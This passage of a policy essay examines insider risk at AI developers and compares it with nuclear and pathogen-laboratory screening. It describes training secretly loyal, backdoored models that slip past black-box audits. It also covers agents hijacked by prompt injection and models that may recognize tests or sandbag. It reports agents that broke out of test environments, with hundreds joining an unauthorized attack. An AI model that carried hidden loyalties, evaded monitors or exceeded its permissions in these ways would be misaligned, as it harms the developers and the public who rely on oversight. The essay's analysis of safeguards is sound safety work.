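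Banerjee and Aarne write that executives "warrant particular scrutiny". Senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The authors also worry about junior researchers, who work directly on the training data and attract less attention than executives. Banerjee and Aarne consider an attack by insiders moderately likely and one by a foreign state more likely.

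In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how easily an auditor could find a limited version of such a loyalty. They trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage users, for example toward violence or sabotage, if the users held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician when acted on. They also learned to refuse when the user did not hold such views or when a similar politician stood to gain. In new conversations, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when the conditions were met, at most 2.5% of the time when the user's views did not fit, and at most 1% of the time when the politician was the wrong one.

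The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty using five methods, such as asking direct questions and writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. All five failed when the auditor did not know which politician the model favored, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10–17% of attempts on the three models.

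Such a rate may be good enough in practice, because an auditor can easily ask many questions. If each question has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 independent questions would expose it at least once about 96% of the time. The suspects at an AI company are also fairly obvious, so the auditor could test for loyalty to each of its leaders by name. But a careful plotter could use fewer poisoned examples. When these made up 12.5% or less of the data, the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the relevant conversations, while direct questions exposed it in at most one attempt out of 30.

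Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor identified poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it became less precise. But Banerjee and Aarne describe another experiment in which an AI judge had exact information about how an attack worked and still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Checks on data may therefore miss sophisticated attacks even if they catch crude ones, and they don't help if the executive decides which data the auditors see.

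### Objections to the argument

Much of the argument depends on AI that does not exist yet. Banerjee and Aarne concede that current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained were small and made no plans of their own. A coup by force would also require armies to depend on AI much more than they do now. These are good reasons not to regard a coup as imminent, but weaker reasons to delay the safeguards, since simple backdoors are already possible and an executive who only wants help with hacking does not need a scheming model.

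A second objection is that laws and corporate controls already restrain executives. Overthrowing a government is a crime, and a wealthy executive has a great deal to lose. Banerjee and Aarne point to Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that power without accountability is dangerous. Each company deceived people for years but eventually faced legal action, so the examples also support the objection. Courts might not be able to act after a successful coup, however. The law may also have a gap. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main US computer-crime statute covers employees who use legitimate access to subvert a model.

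In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that the danger of people using AI to seize power is linked to the danger of AI itself taking power. People who tried to seize power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily have other people supervise it, which would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If so, human plotters matter even to someone whose main fear is AI takeover.

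### The recommendation that reaches the chief executive

Version 3 of the RSP addresses this concern more directly than Anthropic's earlier policies did. Anthropic's recommendation on insiders "with maximal levels of access" covers everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", so the internal usage policy and the controls that support it would have to apply to the chief executive as well as the most privileged technical staff.

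Under the next item on Anthropic's list, which is relevant to hidden loyalties, developers should argue that nobody has deliberately or inadvertently trained their models to have dangerous goals, or that, for some other reason, the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic counts the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as a catastrophe, which would plausibly include an executive's seizure of a major government. A model that quietly nudged officials toward decisions that suited its developer would probably not count.

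The recommendation applies only once a model crosses the threshold for automated research. This fits the argument about coups fairly well, because at that point a company could pull far ahead with very few people. But a model might be good enough at hacking or persuasion to help a malicious executive long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers.

The recommendation is industry-wide, so it also binds Anthropic only under certain conditions about its competitors. Anthropic's own plan to search its development records does cover training data that conflicts with its constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Because the constitution is published, an examiner can compare the data with it instead of guessing what the company intended. The plan does not specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive.

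### Who could enforce it

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve risk assessments under the RSP, so the chief executive would have to approve any argument that the chief executive cannot misuse the company's models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers.

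Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge such arguments, possibly under national regulation. Existing law may not require this. Anthropic handles requirements such as California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized that framework for having no binding provisions on internal deployment.

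A board can dismiss a chief executive but may not be able to enforce the decision. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is unusual because it can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It has five trustees, and the company tries to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The number of directors the trust could elect was meant to rise gradually from one of five to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to install directors willing to do so.

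Anthropic's seven founders also have considerable power under the documents the company filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that they control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, and that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. The share also counts in elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he calls "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trust is a stronger check on one rogue founder than on a group of founders with the staff's support.

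The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The nominations and governance committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Nasdaq would normally require that committee to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

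The trustees and directors also depend on what management tells them. The RSP requires regular briefings for the trust, but an executive with something to hide would probably leave it out. Since April 2026, the trustees have not had to rely on management alone, because they can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer.

These reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They can publish their disagreements, and the company may redact only what the law or its legal rights require. But Anthropic writes the document they review and could leave out a secret project. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

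Outside evaluators who work inside the company might come across a training run that no report mentions. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators even if other companies do not. How much they can find will depend on whether they may examine training data and internal use of models, and on whether an executive can revoke their access.

Employees are more likely to see a plot early, because some of them would have to carry it out. Anthropic lets them report violations of the RSP anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The RSP has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, although the board receives quarterly updates on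 all reports, substantiated or not. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help an engineer with only a suspicion.

Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and whistleblower law gives them a way to report concerns to the authorities. All of these channels work only if someone knows enough to object. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees will see how the company trains its models, so these channels will probably be weakest when the recommendation on executives begins to apply.

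### Secrecy against oversight by staff

Compartmentalization also limits what a loyal employee can notice. Version 3.4 of the RSP entitles fewer staff to read unredacted Risk Reports, though still at least 200. The policy relies on these readers as a check, since they can raise concerns if the public version omits too much for an outsider to judge the risk.

A smaller group of readers can still catch misleading passages. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reader has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a misleading passage, and a 0.1% chance of being malicious. With 2,000 readers, someone is almost certain to report the passage, but there is an 86% chance that at least one reader is malicious. With 200 readers, the chance of a report is still 87%, while the chance of a malicious reader falls to 18%.

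This favorable result assumes that the 200 are as independent as the rest of the staff. The RSP does not specify who selects them. An executive with something to hide could choose people who owed him their careers, or leave out the few who understood the subject. Anthropic could reduce this danger without adding readers by letting the trust choose some of them or by drawing some at random from the staff with the right clearance.

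Version 3.4 raises a similar problem with outside reviewers. Anthropic may now give different sections of a report to different reviewers, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. This protects secrets and lets specialists review what they know. But if one reviewer read about a new model's hacking abilities and another read that three executives could use it without monitoring, neither would necessarily see the danger.

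## AI agents counted as insiders

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It needs some of an employee's access to do that employee's work, so a developer that relies on agents has to decide how far to trust them. Anthropic treats agents much like staff. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* uses "insiders" for both people and AI systems in its goal of monitoring all critical development work.

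### What agents can reach

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company was using agents running on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for research, model training, security and the safeguards for released models, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not always reliably. Anthropic did not let the model manage access controls, but wrote that it still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, and that limited access alone could not rule any of them out.

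By August, Anthropic's staff were also using Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and work by agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic compares models that do important technical work with very little oversight to senior technical employees, whom its ASL-3 Security Standard left out if they could access the weights.

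### The case for changing US policy

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argued in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (June 2026) that US insider-risk policy should cover AI systems. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the fourth works at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

They start from the US government's definition of insider risk as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. They reduce this to two elements: authorized access to something valuable, and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the damage is intended. Because intent isn't required, the definition can be applied to a model without deciding whether it can have intentions. Both a careless clerk and an agent that deletes a database because it misread an instruction would qualify.

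The first element is easy to establish. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users, and the agents they build there may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks.

For the second element, Pistillo and colleagues rely mostly on experiments in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy their own weights. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a test designed to provoke misbehavior may not do so in ordinary use. They also count honest mistakes, which can be demonstrated without such a test.

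Most US insider-risk rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so the programs built on them may not cover AI models. CISA's definition has the same limit. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI systems may therefore pose a higher risk than people. The gap in coverage alone doesn't establish this, because the risk also depends on how often models misbehave, and ordinary computer security restricts models even when no insider-threat office is responsible for them. Their description of the two risks as "functionally indistinguishable" is also too strong. A leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it, but investigators can rerun a model thousands of times under the same conditions, which they can't do with an employee.

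The paper lists whistleblowing by a model as a possible leak of classified information, but its definition covers only reports that the model makes covertly, without informing its developer or the organization using it. An agent that noticed an employee planning to release a pathogen and alerted the company's security team would fall outside this definition and would be acting as a safeguard.

### Which safeguards carry over from people

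Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt the measures it already uses for staff with security clearances. The government would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and withdraw its access if it showed disqualifying behavior. It would also have to renew its approval throughout the model's use, instead of deciding only once, when it buys the model.

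Least access, the rule that nobody gets more permissions than a task requires, may work better for agents than for people. A company can give an agent permissions for one task and remove them an hour later, whereas an engineer may resent losing access she had last week. Logging also works well for agents because they act only through computers, while an employee can describe a training method over lunch without leaving a record. However, agents produce so many logs that only other AI systems can read them all.

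Separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone, transfers less well to AI agents. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 1% chance of approving a harmful change. If their errors are independent, both will approve it one time in 10,000. But if both are copies of the same model and the error comes from a flaw in that model, the second will usually repeat the first one's mistake, and the chance that both approve the change stays close to 1%. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review code changes, many of which other Claude models presumably wrote. A human reviewer, or a model from another developer, would make the second approval more independent.

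Background checks have no direct equivalent for AI models. A model has no debts, criminal record or former employers, so a company has to rely on records of its training and tests of its behavior. The company can put a model through thousands of simulated temptations, many more than it could give a job applicant. However, the model may recognize that it is being tested, in which case a good result may reveal little about how it behaves at other times. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also has to repeat the checks for every new model, which can mean every few months.

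Deterrence is the hardest measure to transfer to AI agents, because a model cannot go to prison or lose its salary. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model, but nobody knows whether this prospect reliably improves a model's behavior, and it might make it worse. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks a model could underperform in tests to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Deterrence still works on the people who set up agents, since a company can discipline an engineer who gives an agent too much access.

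### One employee with many agents

Agents also let a human insider do more. A disloyal employee used to be limited by the hours in her day, her own skills, and the risk of asking a colleague for help. If she directs 50 agents around the clock, they work 8,400 hours a week, 210 times a normal 40-hour week. An agent's hour may be worth less than hers, but it would have to be worth only about 1/210 as much to cancel out that advantage.

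Limiting the number of people with access protects less than it used to, because each person can run many agents. RAND's SL3 measures would let up to 100 loosely supervised researchers run code on a model's weights. If each used 50 agents, 5,000 agents could be working under those 100 names. A quota on outgoing data would have to cover an employee and all her agents together, or the total allowed out would grow with every agent she started.

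If an agent works under Vera's account, investigators may also be unable to distinguish her actions from the agent's in the log. She could blame the agent for something she had ordered, and an innocent colleague might be unable to show that his agent had acted without instructions. Anthropic had a harmless version of this problem when it could not confirm why an unmonitored agent had deleted other people's computing jobs. Giving each agent its own identity, linked to the employee responsible for it, would help.

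However, agents have some disadvantages compared with human accomplices. A model with its normal safeguards may refuse to take part, and the employee's instructions may remain in a log. These disadvantages mostly disappear if the employee has a helpful-only model that nobody monitors, which is another reason to track who has access to such models.

### Agents hijacked by hostile input

Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and shared code. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in this material, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker can then act with the permissions of the employee using the agent, much as if they had taken over her account. This makes the agent a compromised insider, even though the employee is honest and nobody has stolen her password.

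Several of the usual defences do little against a hijacked agent. A background check on the employee using it doesn't help, and neither does confirming her identity with a hardware device if she did so before the agent opened the hostile page. Narrow permissions help more, because a hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow. A company can also keep agents that read outside material away from its most sensitive systems, and require a person to approve any action that is hard to reverse.

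Anthropic's reassuring judgement about hijacked agents and biological weapons concerns what an attacker could learn from the model. It is less relevant to theft or tampering, where the attacker would be more interested in the files and systems the agent can reach.

### Anthropic's sabotage assessments

Anthropic has regularly assessed the chance that its own models will act against it. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* defines sabotage as an AI system using powerful access within an organization to tamper, on its own, with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. A model that altered the results of safety research, even inadvertently, would fit this definition. The report excludes cases in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role, so it would not cover Vera ordering her agents to alter the same results.

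| Assessment | Main models | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Sabotage Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Alignment Risk Update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| System card, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
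| Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic described the first of these as a pilot exercise that prioritized completeness and clarity over speed. In February, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 had no consistent harmful goals, was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, and would find it very difficult to carry out an ambitious plan under its monitoring. METR (2026) agreed with the overall rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

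In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released so far but still rated it riskier than earlier models. Mythos Preview was more capable and worked more independently, so a rare lapse could do more damage. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

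The summary of the June system card initially listed the risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. Two months later, it deliberately raised the rating to "low".

### The Hugging Face breach and the change to "low"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Kumari, OpenAI found that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. It would be extraordinary for more than half of a group of human employees to join an unauthorized attack. A safeguard that assumes most colleagues will refuse is therefore risky when the colleagues are agents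 of the same kind with the same task.

Claude models carried out three break-ins during Anthropic's own security tests. The first happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to Casar. Anthropic said that it had intentionally turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and that a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had given the models internet access. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests, in which the model was meant to have internet access.

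thezvi puts the number of times the models had unintended internet access at 141,006, which works out at one break-in per 47,000 or so. Behavior this rare is hard to find in advance. If every run carried the same risk, a test of 5,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, which it described as motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both are more like the faults of an overzealous employee than those of a spy. An insider program that looks for disloyalty could miss them, because the model is trying to finish its assigned work.

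Axios reports that the incidents contributed to the higher rating in August. According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its arguments supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment that arises naturally, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The ratings are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic had widened their scope from sabotage that could contribute to catastrophes to misalignment that could contribute to "significantly harmful" outcomes.

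thezvi accepts the rating but objects to part of the reasoning. Anthropic argues that a model pursuing a harmful plan would probably have to try more than once and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt, yet the company missed real break-ins for months. The same delay weakens METR's earlier reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident, since a serious incident can evidently go unnoticed for longer than that.

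On 20 October, METR published an outside review of this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A review on these terms can test whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence, but it cannot establish whether the monitoring works as the company describes.

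The August report also covers people who deliberately make a model misaligned, which would include an engineer who plants a backdoor or an executive who wants a secretly loyal model. Anthropic rates this risk as low, arguing that such an attack would be hard to carry out undetected and that few people would have a motive to try. The argument about motive is similar to the one Anthropic used in 2025 to exclude its most trusted staff, and it offers little reassurance about someone recruited by a foreign state. As thezvi points out, rating the risk of deliberate attacks as "low" means the overall risk could not have been "very low", even if Anthropic had been fully confident in its models.

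## Nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories

Nuclear power plants and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens also employ people who could cause a catastrophe. In the United States, both operate under binding rules on whom they may trust, and these rules are far more detailed than anything AI developers have published about their staff. However, there is little evidence that screening identifies dangerous people in advance, so security depends heavily on what a trusted person can do alone.

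### The attacker a plant must be able to defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, requires their defences to be able to stop the attackers in its "design basis threat". This is a general description of the people who might try to sabotage a reactor or steal nuclear material, and according to the NRC it has been part of the regulations since 1979.

The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who are well trained, willing to die, and equipped with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. They have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which may be passive, such as giving information, or active, such as opening doors, disabling alarms or joining the attack. The regulation lists "an internal threat" separately, so a plant must also protect itself against an insider who has no outside accomplices.

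The public text does not give the number of attackers or insiders. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators in the 1990s had to consider a team of three with one passive insider, who could describe the plant but not take part in the assault. The present wording therefore describes a more dangerous insider.

Nuclear plants are normally expected to defend against outside attackers with inside help, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover insiders with access to the model weights. A regulator defines the threat that a plant must defend against, so the plant's operator cannot change it, but Anthropic can change which threats its own standard covers.

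The nuclear rules do not require operators to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, and NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state attackers. Anthropic's exclusion of states that target the company is therefore normal by nuclear standards, but its exclusion of its own trusted engineers is not.

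### How a plant screens and watches its staff

Every US nuclear power plant must have an insider mitigation program under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. The program must monitor whether staff are trustworthy, when they start and afterwards, and limit the damage any of them could do. It draws on the plant's programs for access authorization, fitness for duty, cybersecurity and physical protection.

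People need access authorization to enter the protected parts of a nuclear plant without an escort. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* also requires it for anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security electronically, even from home. An AI company that copied this rule would have to vet its remote engineers as thoroughly as its data centre technicians.

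The operator first verifies the applicant's identity and questions past employers. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the operator must confirm the job through another source. It also reviews the applicant's full credit history and criminal record, and speaks to references who are not close relatives. The applicant then takes a standardized psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews applicants with worrying scores and everyone applying for the jobs most critical to safety and security.

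Once hired, staff must watch their colleagues for behavior that could endanger the plant. They learn to recognize it, pass an examination on it, and take a refresher course about once a year. They must report any concern about a colleague, and a reviewing official then reassesses that person's access. The official must withdraw access during the investigation if there is reason to doubt the person. Staff must also report their own arrests and criminal charges, though not parking or speeding tickets.

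The fitness-for-duty program adds drug and alcohol tests and limits on working hours. Trained observers look for illegal drug use and for impairment "from fatigue or any cause", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Behavioral observation*. The program is largely meant to prevent accidents, but addiction can also make an employee easier to bribe or blackmail.

Before anyone enters the protected area, the operator must also check shared industry databases to confirm that no other plant is currently denying that person access. AI developers have not published any similar procedure. If one dismissed an engineer for copying files, a competitor might hire him without finding out. However, a company could use a shared list to punish a whistleblower.

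If Vera worked at a nuclear plant, a colleague who heard her defend the group that wants to release a pathogen would be legally required to report it, and she could lose her access the same day. Her credit report and criminal record would probably reveal nothing. At an AI company, the colleague might still report her, but whether the company acted on the report would depend on its own procedures.

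The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance to governments, *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats*, distinguishes preventive measures, which reduce the number of potential insiders or discourage them, from protective measures, which detect, delay and stop an act already under way. It also warns that security must not compromise safety. A locked door that delays a saboteur may also delay a worker trying to prevent an accident. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer who needs to shut down a misbehaving agent at night should not have to wait for a second person's approval.

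### The two-person rule

US nuclear weapons crews follow a stricter rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present with a weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together to launch, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both keys. Each officer must also remain in a personnel reliability program, in which supervisors and medical staff keep reassessing whether the officer is fit for the job.

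Multi-party authorization at an AI company is a weaker control than this. Anthropic's description of its procedure does not mention anyone watching what happens after the second person approves access. If Vera got approval to repair a server and copied the weights instead, the approver would still have done his job correctly. A colleague who sat beside her for the whole session and understood her commands would have a fair chance of noticing. This would double the staff time, which would be practical for rare operations on the weights but hardly for everyday research.

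Civilian plants also find the full rule expensive, and US regulations require it only in special circumstances. If an operator learns of a credible threat to its site, it must keep everyone in the most sensitive areas within sight of a second person. Even without such a threat, a reactor control room typically has four to six operators at all times, experts told Insurance Journal (2016). Bertrand Barré, a former executive of the reactor manufacturer Areva, thought this staffing reduced the risk of a suicide mission like the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a pilot locked himself in the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain.

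Requiring a second person does not help if that person is part of the plot, and as the earlier collusion calculations showed, recruitment can quickly undo the benefit. In 1979, two trainee operators at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia together poured caustic soda over fresh reactor fuel. They later said they wanted to expose poor security. In 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers in Montana, all of whom had passed reliability screening, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Neither case came close to a nuclear disaster, but in both, screened colleagues broke rules together.

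### Sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone opened a valve at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp in Belgium. The valve was designed to drain the turbine's lubricating oil quickly in a fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine ran dry and was seriously damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically.

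The sabotage did not release radiation because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant. VRT NWS gave an early estimate of €30 million for repairs, and BRF later put repairs and lost production at almost €140 million. The reactor restarted on 19 December, after 600 people had worked on the turbine.

Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but they never established who. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that there was no camera near the valve and that the badge system "left a lot to be desired". The police also found locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. One witness described a man in dark clothing and glasses, but the police could not trace him. After seven years, the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry without charging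 anyone, though prosecutors still had to decide whether the evidence against certain people justified a trial. The operator, Electrabel, says on its website that it regrets that nobody could identify the culprit.

Screening had not prevented the sabotage. Electrabel's *Security* explains that staff and contractors alike need a favorable result from official screening to enter its plants, so Electrabel does not choose who may enter. Two years before the sabotage, a contractor's technician who had passed a background check and worked at Doel had left to fight in Syria. His case also shows how little an initial check can reveal about what someone will do later.

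Belgium's nuclear regulator responded mainly by limiting what one person could do. It ordered more cameras and changes to the badge system at both of the country's nuclear power stations, and introduced a "four eyes" rule that lets employees enter certain areas only in pairs (The Brussels Times, *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*). Ten years later, it published guidance on following up staff after their first screening, which tells nuclear operators and transport companies to draw up a program against insiders (FANC, 2024).

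xAI never publicly identified the person responsible for the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025, just as the person responsible at Doel was never publicly identified. An AI company should find it easier to identify a saboteur, since almost everything its engineers do passes through a computer that can record it, whereas there was no record of who used the valve at Doel. But if several people can use an account, a log that shows only which account made a change can't identify the person, which is the same weakness a poor badge system has.

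### The anthrax letters and the case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist the government publicly called a "person of interest". He sued, and the government settled in 2008 for about $5.8 million.

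By then the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had worked there for decades and had helped to analyse the powder from one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

Much of the case rested on a flask of spores that Ivins kept. The anthrax in the letters contained several rare genetic variants. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain, found four of these variants together in only eight of them, and traced all eight to his flask. Badge records also showed that he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

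No court tested this evidence, and some of it is weaker than it sounds. More than 100 people had access to spores from the flask. Investigators found no anthrax from the letters in Ivins's home or car, and several colleagues doubted that he could have dried the spores into a powder without anyone noticing. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and that the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. An insider was probably responsible, because very few people outside such laboratories had this strain, but the evidence is less conclusive about which insider it was.

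A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that later studied Ivins's medical records supported the FBI's view of him. It found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from access to anthrax, and that the army could have learned this from records he had given it permission to see. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but its criticism of the army holds whether or not he sent the letters. The army could have found reason for concern by reading the records, without a better psychological test.

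### What changed in pathogen laboratories

Before the letters, US rules covered transferring dangerous pathogens between laboratories but not keeping them. A 2002 law required every laboratory to register with the government if it holds a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on an official list of the most dangerous. Anyone who works with these agents needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks fingerprints and databases for legal grounds to refuse access, such as a serious criminal conviction or links to terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years.

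The law disqualifies someone whom a court has committed to a mental institution, but not someone who sees a psychiatrist voluntarily, as Ivins did. He kept his access to anthrax for years after the law took effect.

The government therefore added a second check after his death. A 2010 executive order led to a shorter list, called Tier 1, of the agents most suitable for causing mass casualties, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Since 2013, laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents have had to assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep reassessing it. They must also have procedures for staff to report their own problems and those of colleagues. Each laboratory decides how to assess people, and the rules do not require a psychological test or a second person in the room.

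A scientist needs FBI approval and a suitability assessment before she can have access to anthrax bacteria. Vera's helpful-only model might tell her how to grow and spread the same bacteria, but no US law requires anyone to vet her. The EU's Code of Practice requires background checks only for people who can reach the weights or the systems that control access to them. The scientist is closer to causing harm because she already has the pathogen. This difference in vetting would matter more if models could reliably guide someone through every step of making a weapon.

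Laboratories must also keep records of what they store, but these protect against theft less well than similar records at a nuclear site. Stolen uranium leaves a shortage that an inspector can measure. Bacteria grow back, so a scientist can take a few cells and leave the official stock unchanged, much as a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. The records may also be incomplete. When the army laboratory at Fort Detrick checked its freezers in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database.

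An insider can steal even measurable material unnoticed by taking a little at a time. In 1992, an engineer at Luch, a Russian nuclear institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in amounts small enough to fall within the losses that the accounting system tolerated. A limit on how much data may leave an AI company's servers has the same weakness if nobody adds up the transfers over months or years.

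### How well the controls work

The best-known study of failures to stop insiders is *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014). They mention an insider who set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel, and think that he and many other saboteurs wanted to send a message to management rather than spread radioactivity. Their main finding is that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They believe the same is true of the other thefts, because nobody had noticed that the material was missing.

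The study is strong evidence that guards and fences alone cannot protect nuclear material. It does not show how often insiders turn malicious, because it starts from known failures and does not count the thefts that controls prevented.

Bunn and Sagan also drew lessons from other fields. They warn managers not to assume that background checks solve the problem, that colleagues will act on warning signs, or that insiders never conspire. One of their cases is the 1984 shooting of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. Their later teaching slides, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018), list the anthrax letters beside the Fort Hood shooting, in which an army psychiatrist killed 13 people. These comparisons are useful because nuclear sites rarely publish their security failures. Plants routinely share reports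 of safety incidents through international bodies, but Bunn and Sagan found "nothing comparable" for security.

Critics of reliability screening can argue that if dangerous employees are rare, even a very good test will flag mostly harmless people. A test that caught 80% of dangerous employees and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless ones would be remarkably good. But if 10 employees out of 10,000 were dangerous, it would flag 8 of them and about 500 harmless colleagues, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be a threat. An employer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose many good scientists, and one that ignored the results would gain nothing from the test.

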